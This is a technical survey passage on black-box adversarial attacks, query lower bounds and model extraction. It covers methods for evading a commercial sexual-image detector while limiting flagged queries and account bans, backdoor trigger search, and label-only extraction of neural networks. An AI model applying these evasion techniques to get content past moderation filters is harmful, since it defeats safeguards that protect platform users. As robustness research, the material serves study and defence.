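In an attack, the floors are positions on the line from an unflagged image to the original, and a broken egg is a flagged query. Suppose a flagged query costs r times c₀ on top of the ordinary price. The average cost, in units of c₀, is about 7 + 3.5r for halving, 11 + 2r for the two-egg method and 50 + r for the one-egg method. Halving is cheapest when r is below about 3, the two-egg method when r is between about 3 and 40, and the one-egg method when r is above about 40. With N floors and k eggs, the number of drops needed grows in proportion to N^(1/k).

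Switching to a one-egg search can reverse the ranking of attacks. OPT, an early attack that measures many distances to the decision boundary, needed 4,975 flagged queries to reach a median ℓ2 distance of 10 on a ResNet-50. With a one-egg search it needed 686, fewer than HopSkipJump's 953, but its unflagged queries rose about 350-fold, to roughly 1.7 million. Saving 267 flagged queries relative to HopSkipJump is therefore worthwhile only if each costs more than about 6,000 unflagged ones, a ratio towards the upper end of the estimated range.

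RayS offers a better trade-off because it can stop measuring a new direction as soon as the distance has shrunk by a tenth, often before any query gets flagged. Stopping early and using a two-egg search cut flagged queries by a factor of 1.77 and unflagged ones by 8%, so the change helps the attacker however much worse a flagged query is than an unflagged one.

Debenedetti and colleagues also tested RayS on a commercial detector of sexual images, which rates images from 1 to 5. They counted an image as flagged if it was rated 4 or 5, and used 200 ImageNet photographs that an open detector had rated as sexual with high confidence. The table shows how many queries it took to reduce the median perturbation to 32/255.

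| Attack | Flagged queries | All queries |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RayS | 172 | 225 |
| RayS with a one-egg search and early stopping | 79 | 311 |

The modified attack makes 86 more queries than the original but 93 fewer flagged ones, so it is cheaper once the surcharge for a flagged query is about the price of an ordinary query. If the surcharge is 1,000 times that price, the modified attack costs less than half as much as the original. Under a rule like Facebook's, which restricts an account after seven violations, it would use up about 12 accounts instead of 25. These penalties are hypothetical, because the detector charged the same for every query and suspended nobody. The perturbations were also noticeable, though the images kept their sexual content.

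### Counting the unflagged queries too

Salmani and colleagues convert the modified HopSkipJump's queries into the number of accounts an attacker would need. If a platform allows each user 2,400 posts a day and bans a user after ten violations, 100 flagged queries use up 10 accounts, but the million or so unflagged queries that go with them require about 400.

Their 2025 method therefore takes the price ratio as an input. If a flagged query costs c* times as much as an unflagged one, all charges included, the attacker tests a point 1/(c* + 1) of the way into the interval from the unflagged end, rather than the middle. With c* = 1 this is ordinary halving, and as c* grows it approaches the one-egg search. With c* = 9, the attacker tests a point a tenth of the way in. The query goes unflagged nine times out of ten, which rules out that tenth of the interval, and otherwise it rules out the other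 nine tenths. Finding one position among 1,000 then costs roughly as much as 38 unflagged queries, compared with 50 for halving.

HopSkipJump uses over 90% of its queries on random changes around a boundary point, and about half of these get flagged. Salmani and colleagues move the centre of these changes slightly into the unflagged region, which makes flagged replies rarer, and give each flagged reply more weight. They compared the smallest perturbation each attack found for the same total cost. With c* = 1,000 and a total cost of 250,000, the two modifications together roughly halved HopSkipJump's median ℓ2 distance on two networks, from 22–24 to 11–12. With c* at 2 or 5, the gains were mostly small. All these tests used laboratory models, so nobody yet knows how much the method would reduce the cost of attacking a live filter.

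### Why 8-bit images make attacks harder

In the laboratory, an attacker can usually send a network any decimal numbers. Real services take ordinary image files, in which every colour value is a whole number from 0 to 255. On a scale from 0 to 1, the smallest possible change to a colour value is therefore 1/255, or about 0.004.

Rounding can erase the small changes that gradient estimation depends on. In the laboratory, Ilyas and colleagues estimated gradients by adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.001. If an attacker adds this noise to an 8-bit image and rounds the result to a valid file, every change smaller than half a level, or 0.00196, is lost, and about 95% of the colour values return to their original values. Larger noise survives rounding, but the attacker then measures the score over a wider region, where curvature makes the gradient estimate less accurate.

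An attacker using RayS can miss small improvements. If a new direction shortens the distance to the boundary from 32 levels to 31.7, the attacker still measures 32. Debenedetti and colleagues presume this is why the commercial detector was harder to evade than their open models. Against the open models, the modified RayS reached a median perturbation of 8/255, a quarter of the size for the commercial detector, with 103 to 181 flagged queries.

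The one-egg search needs fewer queries when its steps are coarser. A distance of 32/255 contains 32 steps of 1/255, but about 125 steps of the size that RayS uses in the laboratory. This helps explain why the modified attack needed only 86 extra queries on the commercial detector.

Rounding colour values hinders attacks that rely on tiny differences, but it does not make a service robust because it does little against larger changes. A perturbation of 0.05 is nearly 13 levels on the 0–255 scale, and DPAttack needed about 20 queries at that limit. SimBA changes a single colour value by 0.2, or 51 levels, at each step.

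### How little small samples prove

Debenedetti and colleagues note that earlier tests of label-only attacks on commercial systems used only three to five images because of the fees. An attack that succeeds on all five images could still have a true success rate as low as 55%, since an attack with that rate would succeed on all five about 5% of the time. A single success, such as the skiers labelled "dog", shows that an attack can work but is very little evidence of how often it does.

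With only fifty images, the 95% confidence interval for SimBA's 70% success rate runs from about 56% to 81%, and the interval for the 84% success rate of its 2020 successor runs from about 71% to 92%. These samples are too small to establish that the later attack succeeds more often. Such intervals also assume that the researchers drew the images at random, which they did not do for the 95.2% result at Clarifai.

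Some tests don't report a success rate. *GreedyPixel* (2025) describes a score-based attack on Google Cloud Vision and Amazon's Rekognition with at most 400 queries per image. The attack tries eight colour changes per pixel, so 400 queries cover 50 pixels. The published examples show the correct label's confidence falling, sometimes to zero, but a lower score does not always mean a wrong answer. On a laboratory ResNet-50, the same attack needed 980 queries on average, more than twice its limit on the live services.

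Cost no longer justifies such small samples. At Google's 2019 price, attacking 1,000 images with 20 queries each would cost $30, while Guo and colleagues' test of 50 images could have cost $375 at 5,000 queries each.

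## Lower bounds on the number of queries an attacker needs

Measured query counts are upper bounds on what the best possible attack needs. A defender who limits queries would rather have a lower bound, a number of queries below which every attack fails, including attacks nobody has thought of. Głuch and Urbanke proved several such bounds for an attacker who wants to fool a classifier on a large share of inputs at once. The bounds are small for realistic classifiers, and they do not cover an attacker who sends new queries for each input.

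### One map for all inputs

Głuch and Urbanke consider tasks with two classes that do not overlap. A learning algorithm produces a classifier f from m randomly drawn training examples. The attacker has unlimited computing power. It knows the distribution of the data, the true label of every point and the learning algorithm, but not which training examples or random numbers the algorithm used.

The attacker may ask at most q yes-or-no questions of the form "Does f put x in class +1?". The point x can be anywhere, and each question can depend on the earlier answers. Then the questions stop, and the attacker must commit to a single map p that moves every possible input by at most ε in the ℓ2 norm. The query complexity is the smallest q for which some attacker achieves

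P[ AR(f, p) ≥ ½ AR(f, ε) ] ≥ 0.99,

where the probability is over the random training examples. If an attacker with the weights could cause errors on 40% of inputs, for instance, the query-limited attacker has to cause errors on at least 20%, and has to manage this for 99% of possible training samples. A more general version replaces ½ with any share α and 0.99 with any probability 1 − κ, and lets the learning algorithm use random numbers.

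The lower bound depends on the attacker not knowing the training examples. An attacker who knew them, and knew that the algorithm used no random numbers, could repeat the training and would need no queries. For the many image classifiers trained on public collections such as ImageNet, the randomness of the training run is the only thing hidden from the attacker.

A classifier can have a low query complexity because it is robust. If it has no adversarial examples, AR(f, ε) is zero, so every map achieves half of that value and the query complexity is also zero.

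### Counting transcripts

Głuch and Urbanke's main tool is a lower bound that comes from counting the possible transcripts, meaning the sequences of queries and answers between the attacker and the model. The attacker's first query is always the same, and each later query depends only on the earlier answers, so q yes-or-no answers allow at most 2^q different transcripts. Each transcript leads to one map, so the attacker can output at most 2^q different maps, however many classifiers training could have produced.

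Say that a map works for a classifier if it causes at least half of the white-box error. Some maps work for more of the possible classifiers than others. Let w be the largest probability that any single map works for a randomly trained classifier:

w = sup_p P(p works).

The attacker can succeed only if at least one of the 2^q maps works for the classifier in question. The probability of that is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, which is at most 2^q · w. Success with probability 1 − κ therefore requires 2^q · w ≥ 1 − κ, or

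q ≥ log₂[(1 − κ)/w].

Głuch and Urbanke reach the same bound through entropy. Each yes-or-no query can at most double the attacker's chance of success, so if the best map works for one classifier in a million, an attacker who wants to succeed 99% of the time needs at least 20 queries. Lowering the target to 1% reduces the bound by fewer than seven queries. Randomizing doesn't help the attacker, because a randomized attacker is a mixture of deterministic ones, and none of those succeeds with probability above 2^q · w, where q is the number of queries and w is the fraction of classifiers for which the best map works.

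More informative replies weaken the bound. If each reply carries b bits, there are up to 2^(bq) transcripts, and the lower bound on q is divided by b. A label from a list of 1,000 carries about ten bits, so a bound of 64 yes-or-no queries becomes a bound of 7 queries. A service that returns a 32-bit score for each of the 1,000 labels sends 32,000 bits per reply, which reduces any yes-or-no bound up to 32,000 to a single query. Counting transcripts therefore proves almost nothing about score-based attackers. *Bits Leaked per Query* (2025) derives a related bound for attacks on language models, in which the number of queries is inversely proportional to the information each reply leaks.

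The bound is large only when w is small, that is, when retraining on a new sample would move the classifier's errors to different places. Głuch and Urbanke describe such a classifier as having a high-entropy decision boundary. If the training data are public and the training program takes all its randomness from a 64-bit seed, at most 2⁶⁴ classifiers are possible, and the best map for the most likely one works with probability at least 2⁻⁶⁴. The counting argument therefore cannot show that the attacker needs more than 64 queries, although the true number may be much higher.

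### Nearest neighbours on two parallel lines

A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each input the label of the closest training example. Głuch and Urbanke study it on a task in the plane where the two classes are parallel line segments of length m, a distance z apart. The training set has about 2m examples, so each segment has on average one per unit of length. The attacker may move each point by z/10.

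The classifier's errors come from gaps between neighbouring training examples. If a point in the middle of a gap on the upper segment moves down by z/10, it is 0.9z from the lower segment. The classifier then mislabels it if the closest examples on its own segment are farther away than that and there is an example almost directly below. A gap has to be about 1.8z long for this to happen. With z = 2, about 3% of gaps are that long.

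The long gaps occur at random, and the examples in one stretch of the segment give no information about those in another. A map that the attacker prepares without querying the model will suit some long gaps and not others. The probability that it suits nearly all of them falls exponentially as m grows, so the logarithm in the counting bound grows in proportion to m. The attacker therefore needs on the order of m queries, and doubling the training set roughly doubles this lower bound.

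The attacker in this theorem must achieve more than the basic definition requires. An attacker who makes no queries can push every point straight towards the other segment, and some will land in long gaps and get the wrong label. The proof gives a lower bound on the queries needed to achieve a share 1 − λ of the white-box error, where λ depends on z, but does not establish the same bound for half of that error.

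Other learning algorithms have very different query complexities on the same task. A linear classifier separates the segments with a straight line. The attacker can find two points on that line, and so the whole boundary, by bisecting between the segments at the left end and again at the right. Ten queries per bisection locate each point to about one part in a thousand, so 20 queries are enough however large m is. A support vector machine chooses the line that stays as far as possible from both classes. With plenty of training examples, that line runs halfway between the segments, z/2 from each, so no push of z/10 can cross it. The classifier then has no adversarial examples, and its query complexity is zero. The most robust of the three classifiers therefore has the lowest query complexity, while the one with the highest has many errors that are hard to locate.

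Głuch and Urbanke conjecture that nearest-neighbour classifiers behave similarly in higher dimensions. The guarantee would then require a lot of training data, because in d dimensions these classifiers typically need a number of training examples that grows like 2 to a power of order d·log d.

### Concentric spheres

The second example uses high-dimensional inputs. The points of one class lie on a sphere of radius 1 in d dimensions, and those of the other lie on a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre. The classifier is a quadratic neural network, with one hidden layer whose units square their inputs. Its decision boundary is an ellipsoid, which ideally lies between the two spheres.

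Such a network can be extremely accurate and still have adversarial examples nearly everywhere. Głuch and Urbanke cite an experiment with d = 500 in which a network trained on a million points had an estimated error of about 10⁻²⁰, but about half of all points had a misclassified point within a distance of 0.18.

The ellipsoid is hard to analyse, so Głuch and Urbanke assume instead that all the network's errors lie in one cap that covers 1% of one of the spheres and points in a random direction. In high dimensions, almost all of a sphere's surface lies close to its equator, so the edge of a 1% cap on the inner sphere is only about 2.3/√d from the plane through the equator, or about 0.10 when d = 500. An attacker who knows the direction and may move points by that distance can push half the sphere into the cap.

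An attacker who doesn't know the direction needs order d queries, again because one map works for few classifiers. If two possible caps point in nearly perpendicular directions, many points on the sphere are close enough to reach either cap but not their overlap. A map can move each of these points into only one of the caps, so it cannot do nearly as well as a white-box attacker against both. In high dimensions, nearly all directions are almost perpendicular to any given direction, so the share of caps for which a map works is exponentially small in d. The logarithm of that share gives a bound of order d.

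There is also an attack that uses on the order of d queries. The attacker queries random points on both spheres and averages those the classifier gets wrong. The resulting vector points towards the middle of the cap, and the attacker's map pushes every input in that direction. No query depends on an earlier answer, so the attacker could send them all at once. This attack achieves half of the white-box error, whereas the lower bound applies only to attacks that achieve a share 1 − λ of it, for some unspecified λ above zero.

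The proof covers only a single cap. Głuch and Urbanke conjecture that the errors of a real quadratic network are at least as hard to exploit, since the region between a sphere and an ellipsoid varies in more ways than a cap does. Their attempt to extend the bound to errors spread over many caps depends on another conjecture. An ellipsoid has about d² parameters, which suggests that order d² queries would be enough to attack the network. If this estimate and the conjecture about quadratic networks are both right, and the hidden constants are close to one, the number of queries needed for d = 500 is between 500 and 250,000.

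If the conjecture holds, a query limit would let networks withstand larger perturbations on this task. Against a white-box attacker, a network with a constant error rate, such as 1%, can be robust only to perturbations of order 1/d. The bound for query-limited attackers applies to perturbations of order 1/√d, which are about 22 times larger when d = 500.

### Accuracy as protection

Głuch and Urbanke's bound for accurate classifiers applies to any task with two separate classes, provided that the learning algorithm meets three conditions:

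1. Every point within ε of the data gets the wrong label with probability at most C·δ, where the probability is over random training samples.
2. With probability at least 0.99, a white-box attacker can cause errors on at least a share η of inputs.
3. With probability at least 0.99, the classifier's ordinary error is at most δ.

The query complexity is then at least

log₂[η/(3Cδ)].

Any fixed map p sends each input x to some point p(x), and by the first condition only a share C·δ of the possible classifiers get that point wrong. Averaged over classifiers, the map therefore causes an error of at most about C·δ. To work, it has to cause an error of at least η/2, which by Markov's inequality happens with probability at most 2Cδ/η. Substituting this for w in the counting bound gives the result, with a factor of 3 instead of 2 to allow for the few cases in which the second or third condition fails.

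For the concentric-spheres network, with η = 0.5, δ = 10⁻²⁰ and C = 1, the formula gives log₂(1.67 × 10¹⁹), or about 64 queries. A more ordinary error of δ = 0.01 gives log₂(16.7), or about 4. Halving the error adds one query to the guarantee. To guarantee 1,000 queries with the same η and C, the error would have to be about 10⁻³⁰², which nobody could achieve or measure.

Even the guarantee of 4 queries assumes C = 1, meaning that the points an attacker can reach are no more likely to be misclassified than ordinary inputs, averaged over retrained classifiers. Image classifiers probably violate this condition. Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013 that an adversarial example for one network often fools another network trained on different images. If a slightly changed photograph fools half of the networks that the same training procedure could produce, C·δ is at least 0.5. With η = 0.5, the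 formula is then negative and guarantees nothing. The attacker can exploit this without any queries, through a transfer attack from a network of the same kind.

### Random cells

A defender can also add entropy on purpose. An earlier paper by Głuch and Urbanke, *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (2019), describes how to turn any accurate classifier into a new one by dividing the input space into random cells. The cells are small enough that none contains points of both classes, and all points in a cell get the same label. A small perturbation can change an input's label only if it moves the input into another cell, and the attacker doesn't know where the random boundaries are.

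The paper prefers cells to randomized smoothing, a defence that labels each input by a vote among noisy copies of it. Smoothing can multiply a classifier's ordinary error by a factor that grows exponentially with d, because a small region of errors may decide the vote over a much larger one. With random cells the ordinary error at most doubles. In terms of queries, the attacker needs at least order

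ε/(√d·ε′).

Here ε is the distance between the two classes and ε′ is the attacker's perturbation limit. The guarantee improves as the attacker's steps get smaller.

The bound is tiny for photographs. If colour values range from 0 to 1, two images with d values each are at most √d apart in the ℓ2 norm, so ε is at most √d and the bound is at most about 1/ε′. Researchers often allow attackers an ℓ2 limit of 5 or more, and for ε′ = 5 the bound is at most 0.2 queries if the hidden constant is one. A guarantee of 100 queries would require ε′ = 0.01, which lets the attacker change only six colour values by one 8-bit level each. Głuch and Urbanke write that a general defence with a guarantee exponential in d would arguably solve the problem of adversarial examples, but this defence's guarantee is far weaker.

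### Attackers who query afresh for each input

RayS, Square and the other attacks in the previous sections are outside this definition because they make new queries to the model for each photograph. An attacker using them never needs to know the whole decision boundary.

Fooling the nearest-neighbour classifier on nearly all vulnerable inputs with one map takes order m queries. An attacker who cares about only a single point can instead query a grid of positions within z/10 of it and check whether any gets the wrong label. The number of positions depends on how small an error region the attacker wants to detect, but not on m. Training the classifier on a billion examples would therefore give a strong guarantee against the attack on nearly all vulnerable inputs without improving protection against the attack on a single point.

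Głuch and Urbanke accept that attacking a given point is a valid problem to study, but say they chose a different one. *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* gives the attacker n particular inputs and requires an adversarial example for every input that has one, so the number of queries is a function of n. This requirement is stricter than what real attackers face, because an attack that breaks 95 of 100 vulnerable images would count as a failure.

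For a single input, Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *A query-optimal algorithm for finding counterfactuals*, proved nearly matching upper and lower bounds. Their setting is a model that accepts or rejects, say, loan applications with d features. The goal is to find the smallest number of features whose change would reverse the decision, which amounts to finding the closest adversarial example in the ℓ0 norm. They assume that the model is monotone, so changing a feature in the favourable direction never turns an acceptance into a rejection. The cost depends on two numbers. One is the distance Δ, the number of features that have to change. The other is the sensitivity S, the largest number of features of any one input that could each reverse the decision on their own. Their algorithm needs

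S^O(Δ) · log d

queries, and for some monotone models every algorithm needs at least S^Ω(Δ) + Ω(log d).

The log d term also comes from counting transcripts. Suppose each of the d features is 0 or 1, the applicant has all zeros, and the model's decision depends only on one secret feature. After q yes-or-no answers, an algorithm can name at most 2^q different features, so it finds the right one with probability at most 2^q/d. If d is 150,528, the number of colour values in a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, an algorithm needs 18 queries to be certain of finding the secret feature. Bisection achieves this by switching on half of the features, checking whether the decision changes, and continuing with the half that contains the secret one. An algorithm that changes only one feature between queries would need at least 75,264 queries for an even chance. High dimension is therefore not much of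 an obstacle in itself, because an attacker can test many features at once.

This is consistent with lower bounds on gradient estimation, which limit only attackers who need an accurate gradient. The attacks described earlier work with very inaccurate gradients or none. *Information-Theoretic Lower Bounds for Zero-Order Stochastic Gradient Estimation* (2020) proves that estimating the gradient of a function with d variables from T noisy values leaves an error of at least order √(d/T), so an accurate gradient for a photograph of this size would take on the order of 150,000 noisy values.

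### When counting understates the cost

Transcript counting can underestimate the number of queries an attacker needs, because it assumes that every query could halve the remaining possibilities. Queries come close to doing so for linear classifiers and for others that an attacker can evade or copy with a number of queries polynomial in d. In many other problems, most queries rule out far fewer possibilities. For example, the S^Ω(Δ) term in Blanc and colleagues' lower bound comes from a model in which nearly every query gets the same answer.

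In that model, S of the features matter, and Δ of those form a secret set. The model accepts an application if exactly the secret features are on among the S, or if any Δ + 1 of the S are on. Starting from all zeros, an attacker can reverse the decision with Δ changes only by guessing the secret set. Each wrong guess of Δ features is rejected, which rules out only that guess. With q queries, there are only q + 1 relevant transcripts, one for each query that could be the first to guess the secret set and one for never guessing it. The chance of success is therefore at most (q + 1) divided by the number of possible secret sets.

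With S = 100 and Δ = 5 there are about 75 million possible sets, so an attacker needs about 38 million queries for an even chance of success. Plain transcript counting gives a lower bound of only 26 queries. The high query requirement depends entirely on the perturbation limit, because an attacker who may change six features instead of five can switch on any six of the hundred and succeed without any queries.

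Testers who search for rare failures face the same difficulty. According to *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026), a tester who samples inputs at random needs ln(1/η)/r queries to have a probability 1 − η of finding a trigger that appears in a fraction r of inputs. To have a 95% chance of finding a trigger that appears in one input per million, the tester needs about three million queries.

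*What Response Marginals Miss* (Hwang and Seok, 2026) shows that even detailed statistics about a model's replies may not reveal how many queries a search needs. Hwang and Seok study backdoors, which are faults planted in a model so that a certain trigger makes it output a chosen target label. The searcher wants any trigger that works, has unlimited computing power, and knows that the model is one of H models. Hwang and Seok built two collections of H models, FAST and SLOW. Each model has exactly one working trigger, and the same triggers work in both collections. For every query, the share of models that would return each label is also the same in both.

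The collections differ only in which models return which label. In most of the FAST collection, each query can reveal one binary digit of the model's number, so a few queries identify it. In SLOW, many replies in a row may each rule out only one model. The table gives the smallest number of queries that guarantees success. Hwang and Seok confirmed these numbers on ResNet-18 image classifiers they trained to behave like the models in each collection.

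| Possible models | FAST, replies with labels | SLOW, replies with labels | Either collection, yes-or-no replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| 24 | 4 | 7 | 23 |
| 48 | 5 | 15 | 47 |

The last column is for a searcher who learns only whether the model returned the target label. Each query then tests a single trigger, and the searcher may have to rule out all but one of the models. For 48 models, the true number of yes-or-no queries needed is 47, but transcript counting gives a lower bound of only 6.

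The gap between the collections grows without limit. With about 1.6 million possible models, FAST needs 20 queries and SLOW needs 524,287. The table also shows that dividing a bound by b may not predict how much the number of queries needed will fall. A reply with one of five labels carries at most 2.3 bits, so seeing labels instead of yes-or-no answers lowers the counting bound by a factor of at most 2.3. But for 48 models in the FAST collection, the same change lowers the number of queries actually needed from 47 to 5, a factor of more than nine.

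## Classifiers that can be evaded or copied with few queries

If some attack always succeeds within a certain number of queries, no lower bound on the queries an attacker needs can be higher than that number. Such attacks need few queries against linear classifiers, which compare a weighted sum of the input's features with a threshold. Researchers have extended these results to some classifiers with curved boundaries and to small neural networks, where attacks can need many more queries.

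### Near-cheapest evasion

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, asked how many queries a spammer needs to get a message past a filter without changing it much. The spammer can submit any message to the filter, and starts with one message that it flags and one that it lets through. There is also an ideal message xᴬ, the one that would sell best. Sending x instead costs

a(x) = Σ aᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢᴬ|,

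where aᵢ is the price of changing feature i by one unit. This is a weighted ℓ1 norm, which adds up the changes to all features. The minimal adversarial cost is the lowest cost of any unflagged message. There is no perturbation limit, and the spammer already has an unflagged message, so the aim is to find a cheap one. Lowd and Meek call a family of classifiers learnable within a factor k if an attacker can always find an unflagged message that costs at most k times the minimum. The number of queries has to be polynomial in the number of features and in the number of digits needed to write down the classifier and the two starting messages.

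Some families of classifiers don't meet this definition. For example, if a filter flags every message except two, a spammer who starts with the less useful of the two can find the other only by a lucky guess or an exponentially long search.

Linear classifiers with continuous features do meet it, with k as close to 1 as the attacker likes. Such a classifier flags x if w·x > T. Changing feature i lowers w·x by at most |wᵢ|/aᵢ per unit of cost, so the lowest-cost evasion changes only the feature with the highest ratio. To find that feature, the attacker needs the relative sizes of the weights.

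### A linear classifier in 100 dimensions

Suppose the classifier has 100 features and flags xᴬ, with w·xᴬ exceeding T by some unknown amount g. If the attacker changes only feature i, the label flips when the change tᵢ satisfies wᵢtᵢ = −g. The weight is therefore −g/tᵢ, and the 100 crossing points together determine the whole boundary:

Σ (xᵢ − xᵢᴬ)/tᵢ = 1.

The unknown g no longer appears. If each crossing lies in a known interval of length R on a known side of xᴬ, ten bisection queries locate it to within R/1,024, so an attacker can recover the boundary with about 1,000 queries across the 100 axes. If the attacker doesn't know the side, one extra query per axis determines it. By the transcript-counting argument, recovering 100 ten-bit numbers also requires at least 1,000 yes-or-no queries. An attacker who sees the sum w·x itself needs only 101 queries, one at xᴬ and one along each axis.

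The assumption about the range can fail, because a feature with zero weight has no crossing and one with a tiny weight has a crossing very far away. If the crossing is very close to xᴬ, the relative error is large. For example, an error of R/1,024 is about a tenth of a distance of R/100. Lowd and Meek's algorithm therefore first increases the step exponentially until the label flips, which gives the order of magnitude of the distance, and then bisects.

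Once the attacker knows the boundary, it can evade the classifier on any other input without further queries. The size of the change needed depends on the norm. If all 100 crossings are at distance 1, the smallest change that evades the classifier has size 1 in the ℓ1 norm, 0.1 in ℓ2 and 0.01 in ℓ∞.

Features that are only present or absent, such as words in an email, are harder to handle. Lowd and Meek proved that even deciding whether a given feature can ever affect the label is NP-complete, so no efficient method is known. They still found an attack that needs at most twice the minimum number of changes when all changes count equally. The attacker starts from the unflagged message and undoes any unnecessary changes, then repeatedly replaces two changes with one until no such replacement works. If a solution with fewer than half as many changes existed, one of its changes would have more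 effect than the two weakest current ones combined, so a replacement would still be possible.

They tested this attack on two linear spam filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. The attacker could add or remove words from a list.

| Filter | Words on the list | Median words changed | Median queries | Maximum queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 23,000 | 23 | 261,000 | 6.5 million |
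| Maximum entropy | 23,000 | 10 | 119,000 | 646,000 |
| Naive Bayes | 1,000 most common | 34 | 25,000 | 656,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 1,000 most common | 12 | 10,000 | 95,000 |

The median cost was 11% to 17% above the minimum, and the highest was 50% above it. These figures exclude the 16% of naive Bayes runs and 28% of maximum entropy runs in which the attacker never found a first word that affected the label. Lowd and Meek designed the algorithm to be easy to analyse, and note that an attacker who knows about spam could use far fewer queries.

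### Classifiers with one convex class

In *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010), Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues extended the guarantee to classifiers in which one of the two classes is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points. A filter that flags everything inside a sphere is an example. Recovering the whole boundary of a convex region can take exponentially many queries, but an attacker doesn't need the whole boundary to find an evasion that changes the input by close to the minimum needed.

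Suppose the flagged class is convex and the cost is the ℓ1 norm. In D dimensions, the inputs that cost at most C form a ball with 2D corners, each of which changes a single feature. If the classifier flags every corner, convexity implies that it flags the whole ball, so evasion must cost more than C. If any corner is unflagged, that corner is an evasion that costs C. The attacker can therefore approximate the minimum evasion cost by bisecting on C. With 100 features, ten rounds narrow a thousandfold range of costs to within 1%, using at most 2,000 queries. A refined version needs order L + √L·D queries, where L is the number of rounds, and no algorithm can guarantee success with fewer than D.

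A service that punishes flagged queries would penalize this attack heavily. Each round stops at the first unflagged corner, so at most ten of those 2,000 queries go unflagged.

The attack is much less efficient if the unflagged class is the convex one, as in an anomaly detector that accepts only inputs inside a sphere of normal behaviour. The ball can then touch the unflagged region without any of the ball's corners being inside it. Nelson and colleagues instead use random walks through the unflagged region, which take on the order of D⁵ queries, ignoring logarithmic factors. With 100 features, that is about ten billion queries if the constant factor is one, so an attack with a polynomial guarantee can still be impractical.

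The choice of norm matters even more. If the flagged class is convex and the cost is the ℓ2 norm, getting within a factor 1 + ρ of the minimum takes at least

[(1 + ρ)² / ((1 + ρ)² − 1)]^((D−2)/2)

queries in the worst case. With 100 features, this is about 1.3 million queries for a factor of two and about 10³⁷ for a factor of 1.1. The reason is geometric. The flagged region might be a round ball with a slice missing on one side, and a query reveals the slice only if it points in nearly the right direction. In high dimensions there are exponentially many such directions. An ℓ1 ball has no such hiding places, because any flat cut into it removes at least one of its 2D corners. Testing the same 200 corners under the ℓ2 norm guarantees only a cost within about ten times the minimum.

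These results are worst cases over every classifier with a convex flagged class. They don't apply to a linear classifier, because the attacker can recover its boundary with about 1,000 queries and then use it for any norm. They also don't show that neural networks are hard to evade, since the attacks on photographs described earlier only need to find a change within a limit, not one close to the smallest.

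### Copying neural networks

Recovering the boundary of a linear classifier is a simple case of model extraction, in which an attacker uses queries to build a copy of the target. If the copy agrees with the target on every input, the attacker can compute gradients on the copy and is in effect a white-box attacker, so limiting further queries gives no protection.

Most of the theory concerns fully connected ReLU networks. A ReLU neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. The network's scores are therefore linear within each region of the input space, and their slopes change where a neuron switches on or off. With one hidden layer, a score has the form

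f(x) = c + Σ aⱼ max(0, wⱼ·x + bⱼ),

and its gradient changes by aⱼwⱼ where neuron j switches. An attacker who sees scores can search along a line for such a point, measure the gradient on both sides and subtract. This gives the neuron's weights up to a scale factor, but leaves open on which side the neuron is active. That missing information is called the neuron's sign. With both the weights and the signs of one layer, the attacker can move on to the next.

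*Normal Alignment* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how score-based extraction developed. An attack published in 2020 recovered the weights in polynomial time but guessed the signs by brute force, which could mean trying 2⁶⁴ combinations for a layer of 64 neurons. In 2024 researchers found polynomial-time methods for the signs, and later work extended practical extraction from three hidden layers to eight.

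An attacker who sees only labels can still trace the decision boundary, though they can't measure the slope of a score. The boundary consists of flat pieces and bends where a neuron switches on or off. The attacker finds many of these bends, works out which belong to the same neuron, and combines their positions to get that neuron's weights up to sign.

Chen, Dong and colleagues published the first attack of this kind in *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024), extracting a network of 100,000 parameters in several hours on one processor core. According to *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024), this method takes exponential time and had worked only on networks with up to four neurons. Such a network can still have 100,000 weights if each of the four neurons has 25,000 inputs. The later paper gave the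 first label-only method that runs in polynomial time with polynomially many queries.

Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, found an exception. A neuron that is active for almost every input rarely causes a bend but still affects the output. A single such neuron can stop the attack, and the chance of seeing it switch can shrink exponentially with depth. To get around this, they work out its weights from the points where neurons in the next layer switch.

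Another obstacle in deep networks is finding each neuron's sign, which tells the attacker on which side of a bend in the decision boundary the neuron is active. The older label-only method follows the boundary in both directions from the bend, on the assumption that a neuron in a later layer will switch on or off sooner on the active side. A bend gives a vote on the sign only if the method reaches such a switch. In layer 8 of one network, only about 2% of the bends gave a vote, and in layers 3 to 7 only about 53% of the votes were right. Tang and colleagues instead compare the two flat pieces of the boundary that meet at the bend, so every bend can give a vote. The vector perpendicular to the piece on the active side tends to be longer because it includes the neuron's own contribution. About 70% of these votes were right in the deep layers. If the votes were independent, a majority of 200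 would be right about 80% of the time at 53% accuracy and almost always at 70%.

They tested both methods, each combined with an algebraic technique, on networks for small images. The attacker already knew the earlier layers and the unsigned weights of the layer under attack.

| Network | Method | Correct signs | Guesses still needed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, 4 hidden layers | older | 296 of 320 | 2⁸² | 1.8 billion |
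| MNIST digits, 4 hidden layers | new | 320 of 320 | none | 439 million |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, 8 hidden layers | older | 469 of 512 | 2⁵² | 48 billion |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, 8 hidden layers | new | 512 of 512 | none | 2.4 billion |

The CIFAR-10 query counts are estimates because the researchers computed the perpendicular vectors from the network's weights. The network's inputs had only 192 values, whereas a full CIFAR-10 image has 3,072.

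In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) recover signs from the bends the attacker has already collected to find the weights, so this step usually takes no further queries. With 50 bends per neuron, they got 506 of 510 signs right in layers 2 to 5 of a network with five hidden layers of 128 neurons. They were also the first to fully extract trained deep ReLU networks from labels alone. These networks had four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons, and the copies gave the same label as the originals on over 98% of random inputs.

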